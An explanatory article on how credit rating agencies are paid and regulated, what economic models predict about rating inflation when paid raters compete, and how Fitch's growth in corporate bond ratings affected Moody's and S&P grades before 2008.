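# Competition among credit rating agencies and rating inflation before 2008

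## How credit ratings work and who pays for them

A credit rating agency is a company that grades borrowers, and the debts they sell, by how likely lenders are to get their money back. Three agencies dominate the business: Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. Borrowers pay for most of the grades, and investors use them for free. In the years before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the agencies gave their highest grade to thousands of securities built from American home loans, then downgraded many of them within a year or two. Many economists think competition for borrowers' fees led the agencies to loosen their standards.

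### The rating scale

Rating agencies usually grade bonds, which are loans divided into pieces that investors can buy and sell. The issuer (a company, a city, a government) receives the money up front, pays interest on set dates and repays the principal at the end. An issuer that misses a payment is in default. Investors want a higher return for taking on more risk of default, so an issuer that looks safe can borrow at a lower interest rate.

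John Moody began publishing letter grades for bonds in 1909, and his competitors copied the idea. The three scales now line up closely, as Crawford (2010), in *CDO Ratings and Systemic Instability*, sets them out:

| Moody's | S&P and Fitch | Rough meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Aaa | AAA | Safest |
| Aa | AA | Very safe |
| A | A | Strong ability to pay |
| Baa | BBB | Adequate; the last investment grade |
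| Ba, B | BB, B | Speculative |
| Caa, Ca | CCC, CC | High risk, or default close |
| C | D | In default |

Most letter grades are further divided into three (A+, A and A-, or A1, A2 and A3 at Moody's), and one step on this finer scale is called a notch. The most important division is between investment-grade bonds, rated BBB- or higher, and speculative bonds, rated BB+ or lower, which are also known as high-yield or junk.

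S&P and Fitch grade the probability of default, while Moody's grades expected loss, which also accounts for how much investors recover after a default. If a bond has a 2 percent chance of default and its holders would then get half their money back, its expected loss is 1 percent. Agencies have long resisted tying any grade to an exact number, and S&P warned in its 2007 guide that the rating process could not support that much precision. But the models behind complex securities require numerical inputs, so all three agencies published "idealized" default rates for each grade anyway. They also traditionally claimed that a grade means the same thing everywhere, so outsiders can check whether an AAA mortgage security was about as safe as an AAA corporate bond, as it should be under that claim.

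### Why a grade is worth having even if nobody believes it

Regulators also use ratings, which changes what an issuer is buying. In 1936 the US bank regulator told banks to limit themselves to securities that "recognized rating manuals" listed as investment grade. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote ratings into its rules for broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves. A broker-dealer must hold a cushion of capital, and it counts its securities toward that cushion at a discount, or "haircut". Under the 1975 rule, the haircut on some securities depended on ratings from at least two "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", or NRSROs.

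The SEC did not say which firms it meant or how a firm might qualify. It first named Moody's, S&P and Fitch in March 1976, in a letter to Lehman Brothers. Smith and Wright (2021), in *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis*, used the SEC's archive to trace how the rule came about. Firms close to the New York Stock Exchange, which already had a similar rule for its members, had proposed the idea. Several SEC officials disliked it, and one, Marc Berman, thought a security's current market price was a better guide than its rating. Smith and Wright found no sign that anyone on either side asked how the rule would affect competition among agencies.

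Many other federal, state and foreign rules then came to use NRSRO status. Many pension funds and money market funds can hold only investment-grade bonds, and insurers must set aside more capital against lower-rated bonds. Before the crisis, the SEC had recognised ten of roughly 150 rating agencies. Rules continued to rely on ratings after the crisis. The Progressive Policy Institute noted that the Federal Reserve's rules for buying corporate bonds during the pandemic referred to NRSRO ratings. The SEC still examines the recognised agencies every year, and its *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* page lists a staff report from April 2026.

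An issuer has two reasons to want a good grade. It may persuade investors that the bond is safe, and it lets certain investors hold the bond, or hold it with less capital, whatever they think of its safety. *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?* (Bae, Driss and Roberts, 2017) reviews a study by Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan that isolated the second effect. In 2003 the SEC granted NRSRO status to a fourth agency, DBRS, which had already rated a number of American issuers. Where DBRS's existing grade was higher than those of Moody's and S&P, the issuer's borrowing costs fell after the decision, most of all near the investment-grade line. Where DBRS's grade was the same or lower, borrowing costs did not change. If investors had come to respect DBRS more, its low grades should have affected borrowing costs too. The legal use of the grade is the better explanation, and it means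 that an issuer can profit from a generous rating even when every investor knows it is too generous.

### From subscribers to issuers

For about their first sixty years, the agencies made their money by selling manuals to investors, an arrangement known as the investor-pays model. It supported only a small industry. According to a 1974 report by the municipal finance expert John Petersen, Moody's never employed more than four people between 1920 and 1935.

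The agencies then began to charge issuers. Histories often place the change in the early 1970s, but Smith and Wright date it to a series of steps between 1968 and 1970, including Moody's October 1970 announcement of its charges for corporate ratings. Under this issuer-pays model, the agency charges the borrower and makes the rating public.

The reason economists give most often is free riding. A rating is only a few letters long, so a subscriber could photocopy the manual or repeat the grade over the telephone, and investors who had not paid would know as much as those who had. Cole and Cooley (2023), in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, modeled this formally and concluded that investor payment is efficient if it can overcome free riding, and otherwise produces too little rating. They contrast this result with what they call the common narrative, in which the switch to issuer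 payment spoiled ratings.

Rising costs are another explanation for the switch to charging issuers. Bond markets had grown larger and more complicated, and covering them required more analysts. The economic historian Richard Sylla counted 800 analysts at S&P and 560 at Moody's by 1995, where each had once had a handful, and he thinks critics of issuer payment undervalue their work. Some accounts also cite the 1970 bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad, which frightened investors and made issuers more willing to pay for ratings that would reassure them. But the first charges to issuers came two years before the bankruptcy, so it can explain at most part of the change. The SEC's 1975 rule came too late to have caused the change, though it surely made issuers more eager to buy ratings.

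Penn Central's bankruptcy was also an early sign that ratings could be unreliable. The unit that rated the railroad's short-term debt kept the grade at "prime" until three weeks before the bankruptcy. SEC investigators reported in 1972 that people in the unit had known by 1969 that the railroad might fail and had told Goldman Sachs, which was selling the debt, but not the public. Moody's and S&P later kept high grades on New York City's bonds until shortly before the city's finances collapsed in 1975. SEC staff criticised both agencies for this in 1977 but did not propose changing their legal status.

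Issuers pay the agencies and want high ratings, while investors want accurate ones. If one agency is strict, an issuer can take its next bond to another, but for most of the twentieth century issuers had hardly any alternative. By Petersen's figures, around 1970 some 60 percent of bonds by value had ratings from both Moody's and S&P, 35 percent from Moody's alone and 5 percent from S&P alone. Even later, nearly every company that sold bonds bought ratings from both, so the two had little to compete for. Fitch, founded in 1913, stayed far behind until new managers recapitalised it in 1989 and it set out to become a full competitor through mergers and its own growth. The three agencies now hold about 85 percent of the market.

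### Structured finance, step by step

The worst rating failures of 2007 and 2008 were in structured finance, which involves pooling loans or bonds and dividing the pool's payments into layers of different risk. Bonds backed by pools of home loans are called residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS), and those backed by loans on offices and shops are called commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS). A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) pools corporate loans, bonds or other securities, and many CDOs before the crisis held pieces of RMBS.

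Suppose a bank gathers home loans worth $100 million. It moves them into a separate legal entity so that the bank's failure would not affect them. The entity then sells bonds to investors in layers called tranches. Each month, the homeowners' interest goes first to the holders of the top tranche, then to the next, and so on down. When homeowners default, the lowest tranche absorbs the losses until it is wiped out, and then the tranche above it starts to take losses.

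A tranche's subordination is the share of the pool that ranks below it. If the agency requires 20 percent subordination for a AAA rating, a bank with a $100 million pool can sell $80 million of AAA bonds. Crawford gives 80 percent as the typical AAA share for a pool of subprime loans (loans to people with poor credit records). If the agency requires only 15 percent, the bank can sell $85 million of AAA bonds against the same loans.

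If the $100 million pool loses 22 percent, AAA holders with 20 percent subordination lose $2 million of their $80 million, or 2.5 percent, because the lower tranches absorb the first $20 million. With 15 percent subordination, AAA holders lose $7 million of their $85 million, or 8.2 percent. If the pool loses 18 percent, AAA holders lose nothing with 20 percent subordination and $3 million with 15 percent. Requiring less subordination for the same grade is therefore a looser standard, and researchers can find the subordination level in the deal documents.

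The looser standard saves the bank money immediately, because lower tranches pay more interest than AAA bonds. If the difference is two percentage points, moving $5 million into the AAA tranche saves $100,000 a year on this small deal. The bank can also redraw its tranches or swap some loans until the agency's model produces the rating the bank wants, which a steel company cannot do with its factories.

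How can risky loans produce safe bonds at all? Crawford borrows an illustration from the economists Joshua Coval, Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford. Take two mortgages, each with a 10 percent chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and sell two equal bonds against them. The junior bond fails if either mortgage defaults. The senior bond fails only if both do. When the two defaults are independent, the chance of both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, so a very safe bond has come out of two doubtful loans. In general, for two loans with the same default probability *p* and a correlation *ρ* between their defaults, the chance that both fail is

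*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If the correlation between defaults is 0.5, the senior bond's risk rises from 1 percent to 5.5 percent. If the correlation is perfect, the risk is 10 percent, the same as for either mortgage alone. The senior bond's grade therefore depends on an estimate of how closely defaults move together. In the early 2000s that estimate relied heavily on judgement, because nobody had seen house prices fall across the whole United States in a modern mortgage market.

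To build a CDO from RMBS, an arranger would buy middle tranches from many mortgage deals, pool them, and sell new tranches against the pool. In one illustration that Crawford reproduces from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the body Congress set up to investigate the crisis, bonds rated around BBB become a CDO that is 76 percent AAA. The weakness is that each of the original tranches covers only a narrow range of losses. In a large sample of subprime deals, the average A tranche began to lose money when its pool had lost about 10 percent, and it was worthless at about 15 percent. A housing slump that pushed losses past 15 percent in every pool would wipe out all such tranches at once, so holding tranches from many deals would not protect a CDO much.

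### Inflation, shopping and catering

Rating inflation occurs when an agency gives ratings higher than its own evidence or stated standard supports, so a given grade comes to represent more risk than it did before.

In rating shopping, an issuer asks several agencies for a rating and publishes only the most favourable. Published ratings will then run high even if every agency is honest. If each agency is independently and equally likely to rate a notch too high, exactly right, or a notch too low, an issuer that picks the better of two ratings gets, on average, 0.44 of a notch more than it deserves. Picking the best of three gets it 0.67. In this example, adding a third agency raises published ratings even though no agency has lowered its standards.

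In rating catering, the agency loosens its own judgement to win or keep business. Catering and rating shopping can happen in the same deal, but they need different remedies. Making issuers disclose every opinion they obtain would address shopping but not catering. The two are also hard to distinguish in data because, as Bae and colleagues point out, researchers cannot see the ratings that an issuer asked for and then dropped.

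Economists judge the quality of ratings by three main measures, and *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses all three to study Fitch's growth. The first is the level of ratings. If grades rise while borrowers' finances stay the same, the standard has probably slipped. Becker and Milbourn count this as a loss of quality even if clever investors adjust for it, because contracts and regulations rely on the letter grades without adjustment. The second is how closely ratings track the yields that investors demand, on the theory that informative grades should line up with market prices. This measure is a little circular, since prices also respond to ratings. The third is how well ratings predict default. This is closest to what users care about but slow to test, since few companies default and those that do may take years. An agency that raised every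 grade by one notch would still rank borrowers equally well, so the level of ratings can reveal a problem that the other measures miss.

### The agencies' defence

The agencies usually reply that their reputation is worth more to them than any one fee. They argue that investors take a rating seriously only because they trust the agency behind it, and that issuers pay only because investors take ratings seriously. An agency that inflated a rating to please one client would therefore risk its income from all the others. Becker and Milbourn collected versions of this argument from the industry. A stock analyst wrote in June 2007 that S&P held that "reputation is more important than revenues", and Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, spoke similarly of reputational capital.

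Evidence from corporate bonds suggests that the agencies did not protect good customers by delaying bad news. Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison examined about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002. If the agencies had been delaying these customers' downgrades, investors should have anticipated them earlier. Instead, investors anticipated rating changes less for large issuers, who pay the most, and for companies about to fall below investment grade, who have the most to lose. Bae and colleagues recall that the usual complaint about the agencies in the 1990s was that they were too tough.

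But the defence depends on each client being small and on mistakes coming to light reasonably soon. Neither condition held as well in structured finance. Bae and colleagues describe it as a concentrated and lucrative market, and a mortgage bond can look healthy for years while house prices rise. The three agencies' combined revenues also rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, with most of the increase coming from complex securities, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which spent two years investigating the crisis.

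### The AAA boom and the downgrades

Moody's gave its top grade to 42,625 residential mortgage securities from 2000 through 2007, according to remarks at a Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission hearing that HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony* quoted. It gave that grade to 9,029 in 2006 alone, or more than 30 every working day. Only four American companies had the same grade at the time of the hearing, though the comparison is a bit unfair because a single mortgage deal can contain several AAA tranches. Moody's gave its top grade to $869 billion of mortgage securities in 2006 and later downgraded 83 percent of them.

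CDOs did worse. The economist Lawrence White, whom Bae and colleagues cite, looked at CDO tranches from 2005 to 2007 that S&P had first rated AAA. By June 30, 2009, S&P had downgraded 90 percent of them, and 80 percent had fallen below investment grade, a drop of at least ten notches.

The mass downgrades began in July 2007, months after the housing market had turned down. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that staff of the Senate subcommittee considered the downgrades, perhaps more than any other single event, the "immediate trigger" of the crisis. Investors who could hold only highly rated bonds now owned bonds that no longer qualified. The size of the downgrades shows how wrong the original ratings were, but doesn't by itself show why. An agency that had honestly misjudged how far house prices could fall together would have had to downgrade on a similar scale to one that had loosened its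 standards for a fee.

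## What economic theory predicts when paid raters compete

In most markets a new competitor is good for customers, and American legislators and regulators wanted more rating agencies for that reason. Since the crisis, economists have built several models of rating agencies that are paid by issuers, and they disagree about whether competition makes ratings better or worse. They disagree mostly about how much an agency loses if investors catch it cheating, and how much investors can see.

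### What a good name is worth

The agencies' defence, that their reputation is worth more than any fee, depends on how much profit they would lose if that reputation were ruined. An honest agency earns some profit each year beyond what its staff and money could earn elsewhere, which economists call a rent. Inflating ratings brings in extra money now but puts future rents at risk. Suppose the rents are $10 million a year. At an interest rate of 10 percent, they are worth $100 million today. If inflating a batch of ratings has a 20 percent chance of ending the business, the expected cost is $20 million, so a gain of $15 million is not worth the risk. If a competitor halves the agency's rents, the expected cost falls to $10 million and the same gain is worth the risk.

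The reputation-rent argument against competition has a more general version, which Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler made in 1981 to explain why firms maintain quality that buyers can't inspect. Becker and Milbourn offer the argument as one explanation for what happened to corporate bond ratings as Fitch grew.

But competition would probably change two things that the sum above holds fixed. A rival should push down the fee an agency can charge for an inflated rating, which makes cheating less tempting. It also gives investors another agency to turn to, which could make a scandal more damaging. Whether competition helps depends on the size of all three effects.

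### A game with one agency

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, put the fee and the reputation into one model, which the *Journal of Finance* published in 2012. An issuer has an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability *p*. The game then runs as follows:

1. The agency posts its fee.
2. The agency receives a private signal about the investment, which is correct with probability *e*, and shows the issuer a report of "good" or "bad".
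3. The issuer either pays the fee and publishes the report, or pays nothing and keeps the report hidden. It then sets a price.
4. Investors decide how much to buy.
5. The investment pays off or defaults.

A share *a* of investors are trusting and take any published rating at face value. The others are sophisticated. They can't see the agency's signal, but they understand its incentives. Bolton and colleagues think of the trusting investors as pension fund managers, whose pay hardly depends on how their investments turn out, and the sophisticated ones as hedge funds, whose pay does.

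No issuer will pay for a bad report, so the agency earns its fee only when it reports "good". If it does so after a bad signal, the investment defaults with probability *ep*. When a default happens, investors learn that the agency lied and ignore it from then on, which costs it future profits worth *L*. The agency therefore inflates the rating whenever its fee is greater than *epL*. An agency that made an honest mistake faces no penalty, because investors in the model can tell a lie from a mistake after a default. Bolton and colleagues call this assumption "somewhat extreme".

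How high can the fee go? Sophisticated investors learn nothing from an agency that calls everything good, so only trusting investors will pay the higher price. Each of them buys two units at a price *G*. With no rating, the issuer could have sold one unit to every investor at a lower price *N*. The inflated rating is therefore worth 2*aG* − *N* per investor to the issuer, and the agency can charge all of it. It inflates if

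2*aG* − *N* > *epL*.

If *G* = $10, *N* = $8, *e* = 0.9, *p* = 0.4 and *L* = $20, the expected cost of lying is 0.9 × 0.4 × $20, or $7.20. When 60 percent of investors are trusting, an inflated rating is worth $12 − $8 = $4, so the agency stays honest. When 90 percent are trusting, an inflated rating is worth $10, so the agency inflates. The agency switches from honesty to inflation at 76 percent. An honest agency must also keep its fee below $7.20, because sophisticated investors would know that an agency charging more had a reason to lie.

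Booms make rating inflation more likely for two reasons. Investors check ratings less when defaults are rare, which raises *a*, and a default is less likely to expose an inflated rating, which lowers *p*. If *p* in the example is halved to 0.2 and prices stay the same, the cost of lying falls to $3.60, and the agency now inflates even when 60 percent of investors are trusting. Bolton and colleagues also find that an agency is more likely to inflate ratings for an issuer that brings it more business, through either large or repeat deals.

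### Why two agencies can do worse than one

With two agencies, the issuer can buy both reports, one or neither. One might expect the main result to be that competition makes agencies lie more, but the model doesn't support that in any simple way. When both agencies inflate, each can charge only for what a *second* good rating adds. If the second rating raises the price from $10 to $10.50, that is 2 × 0.9 × $0.50, or 90 cents, with 90 percent trusting investors. A single agency could have charged $10. Sharing the market presumably lowers *L* as well, but even if *L* halves, the expected cost of lying is still $3.60, and it would not pay both agencies to inflate. (Bolton and colleagues assume away one further temptation, for an agency to cheat while its rival stays honest and collect a large fee whenever the rival's report is bad. They note that allowing it would make two agencies look worse.)

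In a two-period version of the model, *L* is calculated within the model rather than assumed. An agency always inflates in the last period because it has no future profit to lose, and the profit from doing so is what it risks by inflating in the first. Competition reduces the first-period gain from inflating and the profit at risk by the same proportion. Whether there is one agency or two, agencies therefore inflate in the first period if the second matters less than 1/*ep* times as much as the first, which is about 2.8 times with the numbers above.

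Competition does damage because issuers can shop for ratings. Suppose two agencies are honest and each one's signals are right 90 percent of the time. A bad investment has a 10 percent chance of getting a good report from one agency, but a 19 percent chance of getting at least one good report from two. When the agencies disagree, the issuer publishes the good report and hides the bad one. Trusting investors then think the chance of default is 4 percent, when it is 20 percent given both reports. They buy too much, and the issuer sets a price that keeps sophisticated investors out.

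If a second report is also good, the chance of default falls from 4 percent to about half a percent, but investors would have bought two units after one good report anyway. A bad second report would be useful, but investors never see it. Bolton and colleagues therefore find that an honest monopoly is always better than an honest duopoly. An honest duopoly is still better than an inflating monopoly, and an agency that inflates leaves the market worse off than having no agency.

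The result depends on issuers being able to hide reports. If issuers had to buy and publish both ratings, each agency would get its fee whatever it reported, and investors would see both opinions, so two agencies would be better than one. In this model, charging issuers in advance, as the three large agencies agreed to do for some securities in 2008, would remove the agencies' reason to lie but would not stop issuers from shopping for the best rating. An agency paid in advance also has less reason to do careful work. If nobody could check its effort, it might do so little that its report was no better than a coin toss, and then no issuer would hire it.

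### Picking the best of several honest opinions

Skreta and Veldkamp built a theory on shopping alone, in which every agency is honest and unbiased. The earlier example of shopping used errors of one notch, but there is also a simple general answer when errors are normally distributed.

Call the two agencies' errors *X* and *Y*, each averaging zero with standard deviation *σ*, and suppose they are independent. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average of *X* and *Y* is zero on average, so the bias is half the expected gap. The difference *X* − *Y* is normal with standard deviation *σ*√2, and its average size is 2*σ*/√π. Half of that is

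*σ*/√π ≈ 0.56*σ*.

For the best of three, the figure is 3*σ*/(2√π), or about 0.85*σ*. The third agency adds 0.28*σ*, half as much as the second, and a fourth would add 0.18*σ*.

The bias is proportional to *σ*, which measures how much honest agencies disagree. For a plain corporate bond, *σ* might be a quarter of a notch, and the best of three ratings would be a fifth of a notch too high, which hardly matters. If a complicated mortgage security has a *σ* of one and a half notches, the best of three is almost 1.3 notches too high, even though the agencies are just as honest.

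Complexity also affects whether issuers shop for ratings at all. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) explain in *Did Asset Complexity Trigger Ratings Bias?* that an issuer with a simple asset gains by publishing every rating. The ratings are nearly the same, and investors pay more when additional ratings make them surer of what they are buying. Ratings of complex assets differ more, and past some level of disagreement the issuer gains more by hiding the low ratings than by reassuring investors. An issuer who shops may then prefer an even more complex asset, to get a wider spread of ratings to choose from.

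This helps explain why ratings went so wrong only in the 2000s, even though issuers had been paying agencies since around 1970. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that the incentive existed all along but had little effect until complex securities became common. They cite a rise in sales of CDOs built from structured securities, from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006. They think complexity also encourages catering, since an agency has more room to bend its judgement when reasonable people could disagree about the rating.

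More agencies make rating inflation worse if issuers consult more of them. Issuers might not, though Skreta and Veldkamp note that competition could lower fees and so make extra ratings cheaper to collect. Investors also have to be slow to notice, because if they know that an issuer has picked the best of three ratings, they can discount it. Skreta and Veldkamp assume that investors judged complexity from past data, which contained little information about the new securities.

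Shopping can't explain errors that the agencies share. Agencies that use similar data and models make similar mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is *r*, the formula multiplies the bias from shopping by √(1 − *r*), so a correlation of 0.75 cuts it in half. The shared part of the error remains, and comparing ratings won't reveal it. If all three agencies had underestimated how far house prices could fall together, their ratings would have been too high even if issuers had published all of them.

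### Where reputation stops working

Bolton and colleagues mostly took the cost of a damaged reputation as given. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, asked when reputation alone would keep a single agency honest, and concluded that it does so only if the agency gets enough of its income from something other than rating complex products. As an invented example, suppose an agency earns $100 million a year from ordinary bonds and $10 million from complex ones. Inflating the complex ratings would raise that $10 million by half, but with a 10 percent risk of losing a year's total income. The gain is $5 million and the expected loss is $11 million, so the agency stays honest. If the complex business grows to $100 million, the gain rises to $50 million but the expected loss to only $20 million, so the agency has reason to inflate its ratings.

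The same model can produce cycles, in which an agency rates accurately until investors trust it and then uses that trust to sell inflated ratings. A long record of accurate ratings is then weak evidence of future honesty, especially if the agency built it on a different kind of product. This weakens the agencies' defence, because by 2007 they had a good reputation from rating corporate bonds but earned a growing share of their revenue from mortgage securities and CDOs.

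*Believe Only What You See*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that investors can check bond ratings against what happens to the bonds, but in practice could not check ratings of structured securities, which were newer and more complicated. An agency might therefore rate bonds accurately and structured securities inaccurately at the same time, even if its managers' character had not changed.

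Camanho, Deb and Liu (2022), in *Credit rating and competition*, added a second agency to a model where each agency's reputation determines its share of future business. Competition encourages honesty because an agency that loses its reputation loses customers to its rival. But the two agencies also split a market of fixed size, so each has less future income to protect. On balance, Camanho and colleagues find more inflation with two agencies than with one, although entry reduces inflation if the new agency has a high reputation. If the new agency has a low reputation, entry increases inflation, because the dominant agency can lower its standards slightly without losing many customers. This is a problem for a policy of letting in as many agencies as possible, because most new agencies start with almost no reputation.

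Competition might also affect the information that agencies receive. *Financial Reporting and Credit Ratings* (Lee and Schantl, 2018) models a company that publishes its accounts before it buys ratings. A single agency can charge so much for a good rating that the company gains nothing by having one, and so has little reason to falsify its accounts to get it. Competing agencies charge less, so the company keeps more of the benefit of a good rating and has more reason to falsify its accounts.

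### When a grade is a licence

In all the models so far, ratings inflation depends on investors being fooled, or at least learning about cheating too late. The DBRS episode showed that regulation can allow inflation even without this condition.

In 2013, Christian Opp, Marcus Opp and Milton Harris modeled how rules that favour highly rated securities affect a single agency that must spend money to learn about issuers. According to Lee and Schantl's summary, such rules can make ratings more or less informative. A modest legal advantage for highly rated securities can make it more profitable for the agency to sort good issuers from bad ones. If the advantage is large enough, the agency does better by skipping the research and giving high ratings, since buyers want the rating for its legal use. The model has no competing agency, so breaking up the agencies would not obviously fix this problem.

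In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley argue that reputation keeps ratings sound even though issuers pay for them, although some distortion remains because issuers can hide ratings they dislike. They call the worry about issuer payment largely "a distraction" and see regulators' reliance on ratings as the central problem. Their conclusion depends on reputation working well, and Mathis and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that it did in structured finance.

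### The case for competition

The calculation at the start of this section assumed that a scandal ends the agency's business. That may be unrealistic for a monopoly, because investors with no other agency to turn to may keep using it. Suppose a monopoly worth $100 million would lose only a tenth of its business after a scandal, while one of two rivals, each worth $50 million, would lose all of it. Competition would then raise an agency's potential loss from $10 million to $50 million, even though it halves the agency's value.

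Johannes Hörner's *Reputation and Competition* (2002) models firms whose customers see quality only after they buy. When a firm has done well for years, its customers are so convinced of its quality that one bad result barely changes their minds, so it can slack off. Competition gives disappointed customers somewhere better to go. Because they leave after a bad result, the firm has to keep working hard however good its record is. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a similar difference could exist between having one rating agency and having two, but they leave it out of their own model.

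In Hörner's model, however, the firms' customers are the people who use the product. Rating agencies are hired by issuers, so investors who are disappointed by a rating can punish the agency only indirectly, by refusing to pay more for bonds that carry its grade until issuers have no reason to buy it. This could work if many investors pay attention and mistakes come to light quickly. Regulation weakens it, because a grade that investors distrust may still satisfy the rules.

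Alessandro Lizzeri's 1999 model of certifiers supports competition more directly. As Lee and Schantl describe it, a single certifier reveals very little and keeps the whole gain from its service, while certifiers in full competition may reveal everything they know for a minimal fee. The model differs from the later ones mostly in timing. Lizzeri's sellers pay before they learn the result, and certifiers commit in advance to what they will disclose. In the ratings models, issuers see the grade and then decide whether to buy it. The theories therefore conflict less than they seem to, since competition works well when issuers can't reject an unfavorable rating and badly when they can.

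In an earlier model, published in 2007, Bolton and colleagues found that competition reduced misleading advice from banks that sell investment products and advise customers about them, because each bank needed to set its products apart from its rivals'. They attribute the different result for ratings partly to issuers' ability to buy ratings from both agencies, which means the agencies are not always competing for the same sale.

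A new agency might even choose to rate more strictly than the incumbent. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2011), in *Information effect of entry into credit ratings market*, show how this can win business from strong companies that the incumbent has given the same rating as weaker ones, since those companies will pay for a high grade on a tougher scale. But Jeon and Lovo find that free entry can fail to make the best agency the market leader, because an entrant that may be better than the incumbent has no record to prove it.

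Francesco Sangiorgi and Chester Spatt (2017) modeled which ratings issuers disclose when investors are fully rational. If everyone knows that an issuer got three ratings and published only two, investors assume the third is bad and mark the bond down. An issuer whose third rating was only mediocre will publish it to avoid that suspicion. Only the worst ratings are then left to hide, so hiding them is pointless and ratings shopping breaks down. Shopping survives when investors don't know how many ratings the issuer asked for, because a missing rating might never have existed. Investors can allow for the bias on average, but they can't tell which issuers are hiding something, so some money goes to the wrong projects.

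Sangiorgi and Spatt favour making issuers disclose all their contacts with agencies. Under that rule, extra agencies would add information, and ratings shopping would no longer be a reason to keep them out. The rule would be hard to enforce. Skreta and Veldkamp point out that an informal chat about how an agency might rate a deal is hard to tell apart from a rating, and that an issuer can change the deal slightly so that the unwelcome rating no longer applies.

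### What the data could show

These theories overlap, but they differ enough to be worth testing against each other.

| Explanation | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Competition cuts future rents | Grades rise and predict default less well where a rival has gained ground, even if issuers cannot hide ratings |
| Issuers shop among honest agencies | Bias grows with disagreement between agencies; securities with fewer published ratings do worse |
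| Agencies cater to valuable clients | Large and repeat issuers get better grades for the same risk, above all in booms |
| Complex products dominate income | Standards slip as complex products bring in more of an agency's revenue |
| Regulation rewards high grades | Inflation is worst where a grade saves investors the most capital |
| Competition makes reputation count | Ratings improve after entry, most of all where mistakes show up quickly |
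| Agencies made the same honest mistake | Errors look alike across agencies, whatever the client or the number of rivals |

Several patterns fit more than one explanation. Looser standards in a boom could come from agencies catering to issuers, or from honest analysts who are optimistic because they have seen house prices rise for ten years. A security with only one published rating may have done badly because its issuer hid two others, or because it was unusual and few agencies understood it. A test is more convincing if it compares issuers or industries in the same year, since they all share the same boom.

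The models can't settle the question without such tests because their results depend on how many investors are trusting, how likely investors are to catch an inflated rating, and how much business an agency would lose if caught. Nobody has measured these quantities well, and plausible changes in them reverse the result. A model's agreement with the existing evidence shouldn't count for too much either. Bolton and colleagues were already citing Becker and Milbourn's results on Fitch in support of their model in 2010, so the model didn't predict those results in advance.

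Catering and shopping are easiest to tell apart in corporate bonds. Moody's and S&P rate nearly all of them, so issuers have little room to hide an unwelcome rating. If those two agencies' ratings rose as Fitch took business from them, shopping would be a poor explanation.

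## Fitch's entry into corporate bond ratings

For most of the twentieth century, Moody's and S&P had no serious competitor in rating American corporate bonds, but Fitch became one in about a decade. It grew much faster in some industries than in others, which gave economists a way to measure how competition affected the two older agencies. Becker and Milbourn concluded that competition made their ratings more generous and less informative. A later team reexamined the question and found no effect on the level of ratings.

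### How Fitch caught up

Fitch grew partly by winning business and partly by buying other agencies. In 1997 it merged with IBCA, which specialised in rating financial institutions. Nancy Stroker, a managing director at Fitch, told a House subcommittee in 2005 that the merger was the first step in a plan to compete with Moody's and S&P worldwide in every kind of debt. In 2000 Fitch bought Duff & Phelps Credit Rating, an American agency, and Thomson BankWatch, a Canadian one, and its share of corporate bond ratings rose sharply.

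In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Becker and Milbourn calculated these shares from about 1.1 million ratings by the three agencies, which they sorted into 24 industries. Fitch's growth was very uneven:

| Industry | Fitch's average share, 1995–2000 | Fitch's average share, 2001–2006 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
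| Real estate and leasing | 17% | 42% | +25 |
| Construction | 8% | 28% | +20 |
| Finance and insurance | 30% | 36% | +6 |
| Utilities | 29% | 34% | +5 |
| Air, water and truck transport, and pipelines | 12% | 15% | +3 |

Fitch's share of ratings is a rough measure of competition. Becker and Milbourn would have preferred its share of revenue, but they couldn't get the data. Acquisitions also complicate the measure. Fitch's share rose when it bought Duff & Phelps in 2000, even though issuers then had one fewer agency to choose from. Becker and Milbourn got similar results when they repeated their tests of rating levels without 2000, and again with only the years after it.

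### Comparing changes across industries

Suppose banks have high ratings and also use Fitch a lot, simply because they are banks. A comparison of banks with builders would then make it look as if Fitch's presence raised ratings. To avoid this, Becker and Milbourn estimated an equation of the form

rating = industry constant + year constant + *β* × Fitch's share + error.

Economists call these constants fixed effects. Each industry's constant accounts for anything that makes it permanently safer or riskier than others, and each year's constant accounts for anything that moves all industries together, such as a recession. The remaining comparison is between changes, such as whether ratings improved more in real estate, where Fitch's share rose by 25 points, than in transport, where it rose by 3.

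Suppose the average rating fell between the two periods by 0.1 of a notch in real estate and by 0.4 in transport. Real estate did better by 0.3 of a notch, and Fitch's share there rose by 22 percentage points more than in transport, so *β* would be 0.3 ÷ 0.22, or about 1.4. Ratings fell in both industries in this example, and average company ratings did fall slightly over the years Becker and Milbourn studied. When they report that competition raised ratings, they mean that ratings were higher than they would otherwise have been.

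### More generous ratings

The actual estimate of *β* for company ratings was 1.325. A typical difference in Fitch's share (one standard deviation) was 0.142, or about 14 percentage points. Multiplying the two gives 0.19 of a notch, as if one company in five had received a one-notch upgrade. Becker and Milbourn also ran stricter comparisons, and tests on individual bonds:

| Comparison | Effect of a 14-point rise in Fitch's share |
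|---|---|
| Companies, allowing for industry and year | 0.19 of a notch |
| The same company over time, allowing for year and its accounts | 0.11 |
| Bonds, allowing for industry, year and the bond's previous rating | 0.06 |
| The same bond over time, with the same allowances | 0.07 |
| The same bond over time, leaving out financial companies | 0.10 |

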